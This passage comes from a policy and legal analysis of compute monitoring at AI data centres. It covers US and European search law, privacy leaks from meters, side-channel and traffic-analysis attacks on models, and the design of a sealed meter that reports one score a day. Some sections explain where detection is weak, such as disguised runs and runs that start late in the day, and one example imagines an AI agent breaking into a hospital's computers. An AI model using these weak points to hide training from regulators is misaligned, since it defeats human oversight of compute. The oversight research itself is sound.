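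A regulator could search in stages without repeating this mistake. The provider would first send each customer's total chip-hours, identified only by a customer number. It would then send job records for customers whose totals exceeded a statutory limit, and finally the names of those whose records did not match any declaration. Officials could not pick a customer out of curiosity or because a competitor had complained.

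### A compulsory meter inside the building

If officials enter a data centre and attach a meter without the operator's consent, they are almost certainly conducting a search. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car, because they had physically intruded on his property to obtain information. The dispute would therefore be about whether the search was reasonable.

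In the regulator's favour, a power meter reveals very little. It cannot capture files or conversations, and it disrupts work less than repeated visits would. Continuous monitoring of power-plant emissions is an established precedent. A sealed meter could also spare an innocent operator some inspections.

The operator would object that a permanent meter, unlike an inspection, would keep collecting data for years after a judge had considered the reasons for it. In the Barlow's case, by contrast, a lower court's order authorised a single inspection for a defined purpose, to be completed promptly. The Supreme Court has often said that the Fourth Amendment should place obstacles in the way of "a too permeating police surveillance".

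A fishing case shows how a court could decide such a dispute. A federal rule required charter boats in the Gulf of Mexico to carry a device that continuously transmitted their position. In *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2023), the Fifth Circuit set the rule aside because Congress had not authorised the requirement and the agency had not properly addressed Fourth Amendment objections. Federal courts must follow the decision in Texas and Louisiana, where there are large AI sites, including Stargate Abilene. An agency would be unwise to impose meters under a vague general power. Congress should authorise them expressly and explain why occasional inspections are not enough.

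Ownership of the meter also matters, because the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a law forcing an owner to accept another party's permanent installation was a taking, even though the installation was only a cable-television box and wires on a block of flats. The Court suggested that the result might be different if the landlord had to provide the equipment and owned it. A statute could therefore require the operator to buy an approved meter and let the regulator test and seal it.

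Another advantage of an operator-owned meter is that the duty to measure and report looks more like the banks' duty in *Shultz* than like a government search. The seal and a surprise calibration check, under an administrative warrant if necessary, would partly protect the regulator against false readings. The regulator would still need a right of entry to use the current probes described earlier, because inspectors would want to move them between chips without notice.

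### Business premises in Europe

European courts also protect businesses, but they place more weight on whether a measure is proportionate to its aim. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, the home and correspondence. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a company's offices can count as its home. French investigators had raided 56 construction companies at once and taken several thousand documents, without a judge's permission. The court accepted that governments may have wider powers over business premises than over private houses, but it found a violation of Article 8 because the investigators' powers were too broad and had too few safeguards.

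An inspection does not always need a judge's prior approval. In *Deutsche Bahn v. Commission* (2015), the German railway company challenged inspections by EU competition officials, who had acted on the European Commission's own decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that full review by a court afterwards was a sufficient safeguard.

However, the court annulled two later inspection decisions because of how the Commission had handled the first inspection, which concerned electricity supplied to trains. Before it began, the Commission had told its inspectors about a separate suspicion, involving freight terminals, that the inspection decision did not mention. The inspectors then found documents on that subject. Inspectors may act on evidence outside the stated purpose if they come across it by accident, but not if they were prepared in advance to look for it. The AI Office would face the same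 problem if it inspected a company's chatbot in the hope of finding an undeclared training run.

An inspector who copies one company's data from a shared computer may also take other companies' data. In *Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013), tax officials demanded a copy of everything on a server that three companies used. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the demand, partly because officials had kept the copy sealed while the companies' complaint was pending and had to return or destroy irrelevant material. A European regulator could apply the same safeguards at a cloud data centre, although it could usually check the provider's chip-hour records instead, which would be less intrusive.

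To be proportionate, a monitoring measure must be capable of achieving its purpose, and officials should not use it if a gentler one would work as well. Its burden must also be reasonable in relation to its benefit. Public satellite images raise few difficulties under this test, and a provider's totals raise only slightly more. A continuous, high-frequency meter would be easier to justify at a site with 100,000 accelerators than at a small data centre that could not complete a training run above the threshold in any useful time. The regulator would also have to show that the meter works, which would be difficult today because detection rates come only from simulations. A trial at a few sites should therefore come before any general metering requirement.

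### Writing a power that would survive a challenge

A lawful statute would start with a narrow scope. For example, it could cover only sites able to train a model above the compute threshold within 90 days. For a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, such a site would need about 3,200 chips as fast as the H100, running at 40% utilisation. The statute should list the records that officials may demand, such as chip-hours, job schedules and power readings, and exclude customers' files unless a judge approves access. It should also limit how officials may use the results. If they enter mainly to gather evidence for a criminal prosecution, they will need an ordinary criminal warrant, because the easier standard applies only to regulatory checks.

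Fixed rules can limit the regulator's discretion. The regulator would publish how often it inspects sites of each size and choose the dates at random. It would set each detector's alarm threshold before looking at the readings, and write down which anomalies justify which demands. These rules would help it obtain warrants under the standard in the Barlow's case. They would also protect developers from being inspected because they publicly criticised the government.

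The right kind of judicial review depends on whether the regulator needs to surprise the operator. For a visit, a judge should be able to issue a warrant without notice, because an operator could stop or relabel a job in minutes. For records, the company should have time to object, perhaps 48 hours, while a court order requires it to preserve them. A permanent meter needs something in between, such as court approval that expires after a year unless the regulator can show that the meter is still necessary. Because the case law is unsettled, officials would be wise to get a warrant even where they believe they don't need one. The police in *Chatrie* had a warrant, which a trial court found defective. The court still admitted their evidence because they had relied on the warrant in good faith.

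In an emergency, even a two-hour wait for a judge might be too long. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Chatrie* that officials may search without a warrant when the need is compelling enough to make this objectively reasonable. An example would be an AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers while inspectors are on the phone to the developer. A power reading that merely looks like training would not justify skipping the warrant, since a few hours' delay would rarely matter. A statute could let a senior official authorise entry or a halt in an emergency, limited to the systems involved, and require the regulator to justify it to a judge within a day. If the judge disagreed, the halt would end and the regulator would have to delete what it had collected.

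## What could monitoring expose about customers and developers?

Even data that a regulator obtains lawfully can do harm if they reveal more than it needs to know, or if they reach a competitor or a foreign intelligence service. The table lists six kinds of monitoring data, roughly from the least revealing to the most:

| Data | What someone could learn from them | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|
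| Building power | When a large run starts, stops or fails | Developer |
| Chip counters, read once a second | What type of work each chip is doing, and when it changes | Developer, and customers who rent the chips |
| High-frequency current from one chip | Possibly the design of the model | Developer |
| Network metadata: the size, timing and addresses of messages, without their contents | Which model a person is using, and for what kind of task | Users and business customers |
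| Job logs | Who rented how many chips, project names, staff accounts, failed experiments | Customers, developers and their staff |
| Model files, code and training data | The model itself, and any personal data in the training set | All of them |

Which monitoring data is most sensitive depends on whose interests are at stake. For example, network metadata can expose a chatbot's users, while a job log may contain nothing about them.

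Nobody could read a user's prompt from a building's power draw, but a rival could learn something about a training run. According to Kimpson and colleagues, the rate at which training steps repeat depends on the model's size, the amount of data in each step, how the developer divides the work among chips, and the hardware. A rival could not separate these factors from a single frequency, but a sudden change in the rate could show that the developer had changed its settings partway through a run.

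Rahman and Tajdari describe chip counters as privacy-preserving because reading them requires no access to a model's parameters, training data or settings. However, people can infer more from the readings than the counters directly record. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) lists earlier attacks that recovered a model's architecture through Intel's and NVIDIA's power-monitoring tools. Taking only one reading a second should make such attacks harder, because each reading averages over many steps of a calculation.

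### A model's design from a power cable

A model's architecture is the number, type, size and order of its layers. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) recovered the architectures of neural networks running on a GPU by placing a $3 magnetic sensor within millimetres of its power cable. The sensor took 47,000 readings a second. The researchers identified the exact sequence of operations in 40 of 64 test networks. When they reconstructed seven well-known image-recognition networks and trained the copies from scratch, the copies performed about as well as the originals. The largest copy classified 91.9% of test images correctly, compared with 91.6% for the original.

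The method worked under fairly narrow conditions. The researchers had to know the size of the network's input, and they got the best results after practising on the same model of GPU. Each network ran on a single chip, whereas developers split a frontier model across many. The signal depended on the type of operation, not the numbers involved, so the method revealed a network's design but not its parameters.

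A building meter is far from these conditions, since it takes only two readings a second and measures the combined power of thousands of chips. The current probe that Gargiulo and Kulp tested is much closer. It takes readings about 200 times as often as the magnetic sensor did, and keeping only one in 256, which hardly affected their classifier, would still leave about 39,000 a second. A regulator should therefore assume that recordings from such a probe could contain trade secrets, even though Maia and colleagues did not test their method on large language models.

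Of the two chip-level instruments, the counters probably leak less information, but the probe's readings are harder for the operator to falsify.

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) went beyond architecture and recovered parameters, though only from a two-layer network on a small GPU module. They knew what data the network was processing, and their probe sat next to the exposed chip and took 20 billion readings a second. They also detected signals from a language model on a consumer GPU from a metre away, through glass, but they call this work exploratory. No meter proposed for regulators comes close to the capability of this equipment, so the findings are a better reason to control what inspectors and other visitors carry into a data hall than to worry about the meters.

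### Text from a model's routing choices

Many language models contain parts called experts, and a router selects a few of them to process each token. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) tested whether someone who saw only these selections could reconstruct the text. The test used an OpenAI model with 24 layers, whose router picks 4 of 32 experts in each layer. Given the complete list of selections, a program correctly identified 91.2% of the tokens in passages of 32 tokens.

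The researchers took the list from the model itself, not from measurements of a chip. They did not test the program on choices from only some of the layers, on long passages, or on a different model. Random errors in the list made the program less accurate, but it could still recover text.

A simple calculation shows how far a building meter is from recording enough information to do this. Suppose each reading has 16 bits, which is enough to distinguish 65,536 levels of power. Two readings a second then carry at most 32 bits. Identifying one token from this model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes up to:

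log₂(201,088) ≈ 17.6 bits

Even if the readings contained only text, they could carry just a few words a second for the whole building, where thousands of chips may be answering users at once.

More detailed measurements could come closer to revealing users' text. Nuriyev and Kulp cite earlier research that inferred routing choices from a GPU's performance counters, which are more detailed than the nine basic readings Rahman and Tajdari used. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that extracts output tokens and users' prompts from the electromagnetic emissions of small devices outside data centres. A regulator does not need performance counters or routing records to detect training. Nuriyev and Kulp recommend protecting routing records as carefully as the text itself, so a regulator should exclude these records from the job logs it demands.

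### What encrypted traffic reveals

Encryption hides a message's contents, but not its size or timing. Chatbots usually send their answers in small pieces as they generate them, which creates a recognisable pattern. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten language models. A program identified the model with 97.7% accuracy from the size, direction and timing of the data packets. It also sorted prompts into six categories, such as programming and mathematics, with 76.7% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing. When groups of agents worked together, it identified the type of task in up to 90.7% of cases.

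These tests were easier than spying on a real data centre. The program chose from a list of possible answers, and the researchers had already separated the traffic into individual conversations. The models were also small and ran on the researchers' own server. Still, the attack needs only the kind of record that a traffic log at a data centre's boundary might contain. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an attack that infers whether a conversation concerns a chosen sensitive topic, and lists government agencies among the observers that could carry it out.

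A regulator can avoid collecting most of this information. It needs a detailed log of connections leaving the training network to find out whether a training run has reached the internet, but it could ask for only daily traffic totals from the network that serves customers. Those totals don't preserve the pattern of individual packets. This works only if the operator keeps the two networks separate.

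### Users' personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about an identified or identifiable person. It covers a staff member's name in a job log and can cover a user's internet address. It normally does not cover the power draw of a building with 100,000 chips, and it does not protect companies' information as such.

The GDPR allows public authorities to handle personal data to carry out tasks the law gives them. They may collect only what they need for a stated purpose, and must delete or anonymise it when they no longer need it. A separate regulation applies similar principles to EU institutions, including the AI Office. A national authority could probably justify collecting the name of the engineer who started a suspicious job, but would have much more trouble justifying a year of connection records for everyone who used a chatbot.

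### Customers' confidential business

A company that rents chips may want to hide how much it spends on AI, or that it is developing a model at all. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what a provider of computing services to the public may tell the government about its customers, whether they are people or companies. Officials can subpoena a customer's name, address, payment details, and length and types of service. For other records, such as detailed telemetry, they generally need the customer's consent, a warrant, or a court order connected with a criminal investigation.

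A regulator making routine checks has no criminal investigation to cite. Congress should therefore write an express exception to the act if it wants compute providers to report customers' chip-hours automatically, regardless of what the Fourth Amendment allows. The act would not protect a developer that uses only its own data centre, because it is not a customer of a public service.

In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, which they must keep secure and delete once it is no longer needed. The article does not give developers a general right to withhold information.

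### Developers' trade secrets

American law treats information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. A model's architecture, its training settings and perhaps the schedule of a training run could qualify. A federal official who discloses a trade secret without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year.

Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act's fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the exemption protects commercial information at least when the owner customarily keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. An AI regulator should therefore give that assurance in writing before it collects any readings.

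A government that breaks such a promise may also have to pay compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to the Environmental Protection Agency disclosing its test data and using them to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so disclosing or using them can be a taking that requires compensation. The result depended on what the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. After 1978, Monsanto knew that the agency might use or disclose its data, and submitted them anyway to get permission to sell its products.

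A government might owe compensation even if it promises developers nothing, because a developer that had to accept monitoring to stay in business could argue that it never agreed to the bargain. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court ruled for tobacco companies that objected to a Massachusetts law allowing the state to publish their ingredient lists.

### Misuse by officials and theft

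Legal protection is weaker when the government itself wants to misuse the data. O'Gara and colleagues warn that poorly designed monitoring hardware could help governments expand surveillance and suppress legitimate activity. For example, officials could use customer records to find out which newspapers or opposition groups were training their own models. An official who learned from a power meter that a large training run had just finished could warn a competitor or buy shares before the developer announced the model.

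A central database would also attract thieves, since it would show where a country's most valuable chips were and which sites had unresolved security alerts. American financial regulators have spent more than a decade arguing about a similar risk. After share prices plunged and recovered within minutes in May 2010, regulators struggled to work out who had traded what. In 2012, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the exchanges to plan the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of every order and trade in American shares and options. The SEC initially wanted it to include investors' names, dates of birth and social security numbers.

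In 2017, the SEC disclosed that hackers had broken into its system for company filings the year before. Critics asked how it could protect a much larger database. In 2020, the SEC allowed that database to operate without social security numbers, full dates of birth or account numbers. In February 2025, it let brokers stop reporting most individuals' names, addresses and years of birth. By then, investors had sued, arguing that the whole database was an unreasonable search.

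The audit trail still gives each investor a code, so regulators can follow one person's trades and ask the broker for a name when they need it. An AI regulator could similarly leave customers' names with the compute provider. This would protect small customers well, but a code would not hide the identity of a customer that rented 60,000 chips, because so few companies could rent that many.

### What the safeguards cost

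Taking fewer readings is the simplest way to limit what monitoring exposes, but with a building meter, detection falls sharply below two readings a second. At one reading every two seconds, the detector that Kimpson and colleagues simulated did no better than chance.

Deleting monitoring data quickly limits how much a thief can steal at once, but it can destroy evidence of problems that people recognise late. For example, OpenAI connected its tests with the Hugging Face break-in about 55 days after the first warning signs. A regulator that deleted security logs after 30 days would have lost the earliest ones by then. Regulators could keep security logs from training networks for six months and delete routine power readings after one month.

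**Separation of roles** means no single official can see everything. One team might receive alarms identified only by a site number, while another holds the names and releases them when an alarm meets a written standard. A log of every search would help expose officials who looked up a company without a reason. Separating roles requires more staff. It also slows investigations, so the regulator would need a faster procedure for emergencies.

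**Protected hardware** runs a program in a sealed part of the chip that the machine's owner cannot read. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers could use it to prove what type of training data they used, or that they ran a particular safety test, without showing anyone the data or code. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) cites a performance loss of 4% to 8% on Nvidia's H100. If that applied to training on the 100,000-chip cluster, a 29-day run would take one to two days longer and cost about $6 million to $11 million more at the illustrative rental price. Most tests have used models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, so the slowdown for larger ones is uncertain. The hardware also doesn't hide how much power a chip draws.

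**Cryptographic proofs** let a company show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Proving that an entire frontier run followed the rules would take far too much computation today, but proving a simple sum is practical. A provider could give the regulator a sealed code for each job's chip-hours and prove that a customer's total was below the limit without disclosing any individual job. The proof would show only that the provider had added its figures correctly, so the regulator would still have to check the figures against an independent meter.

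### A meter that reports one score a day

Analysing readings on site can protect a developer without reducing the number of readings. Suppose a site has declared that it is running inference, and a sealed box on its power supply takes two readings a second, or 172,800 a day. The box runs the day-long test by Kimpson and colleagues, which keeps a running product of the evidence from the day's 288 five-minute windows. At midnight, the box sends the regulator only the highest value the product reached, then resets the product to 1.

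Each day's score tells the regulator whether the site's power had a training-like rhythm, but not the site's total power, the iteration cadence or the hours when customers were busiest. Over several weeks, the scores would show roughly which day a run started and ended. Detecting such runs is the meter's purpose at a site that has declared inference, but at a site with permission to train, the same scores would reveal the developer's schedule. The exact score also shows how clear and persistent the rhythm was. If the regulator needs only an alarm, the meter could send "yes" or "no" instead.

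The largest loss is time. The box could detect an undisguised training run within ten minutes, but the regulator might not hear about it for almost 24 hours. Detection can be this fast because a window that scores higher than all 5,000 simulated inference windows used for comparison has an evidence value of about 35. Multiplying the values for two such windows gives about 1,250, which is above the alarm threshold of 1,000.

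Runs that start late in the day are also harder to detect. On average, ordinary inference multiplies the product by about 0.82 per window. If training begins at 6 p.m., after 216 windows of inference, the product has fallen to about:

0.82⁢²¹⁶ ≈ 10⁻¹⁸

An undisguised run could still raise it above 1,000 in a little over an hour, but a well-hidden run might not do so before midnight. The box would then have to detect the run the next day.

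The regulator also loses the chance to look at the readings again, so it can't check whether an alarm came from a known piece of equipment, search for the short bursts that reinforcement learning might produce, or see whether two sites sped up and slowed down together. The box could instead encrypt the readings and keep them for 30 days. At two bytes per reading, they would take up about 10 megabytes. The regulator could obtain the readings for a flagged day with a judge's approval, and the box would delete the rest.

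The operator would want to know that the box sends nothing else. The operator could inspect each message before it leaves the building, and a digital signature would let the regulator detect any change to it. Under the same arrangement, the box could send an alarm as soon as the product passed 1,000. This would remove most of the delay and give the regulator no additional information except the time of the alarm.
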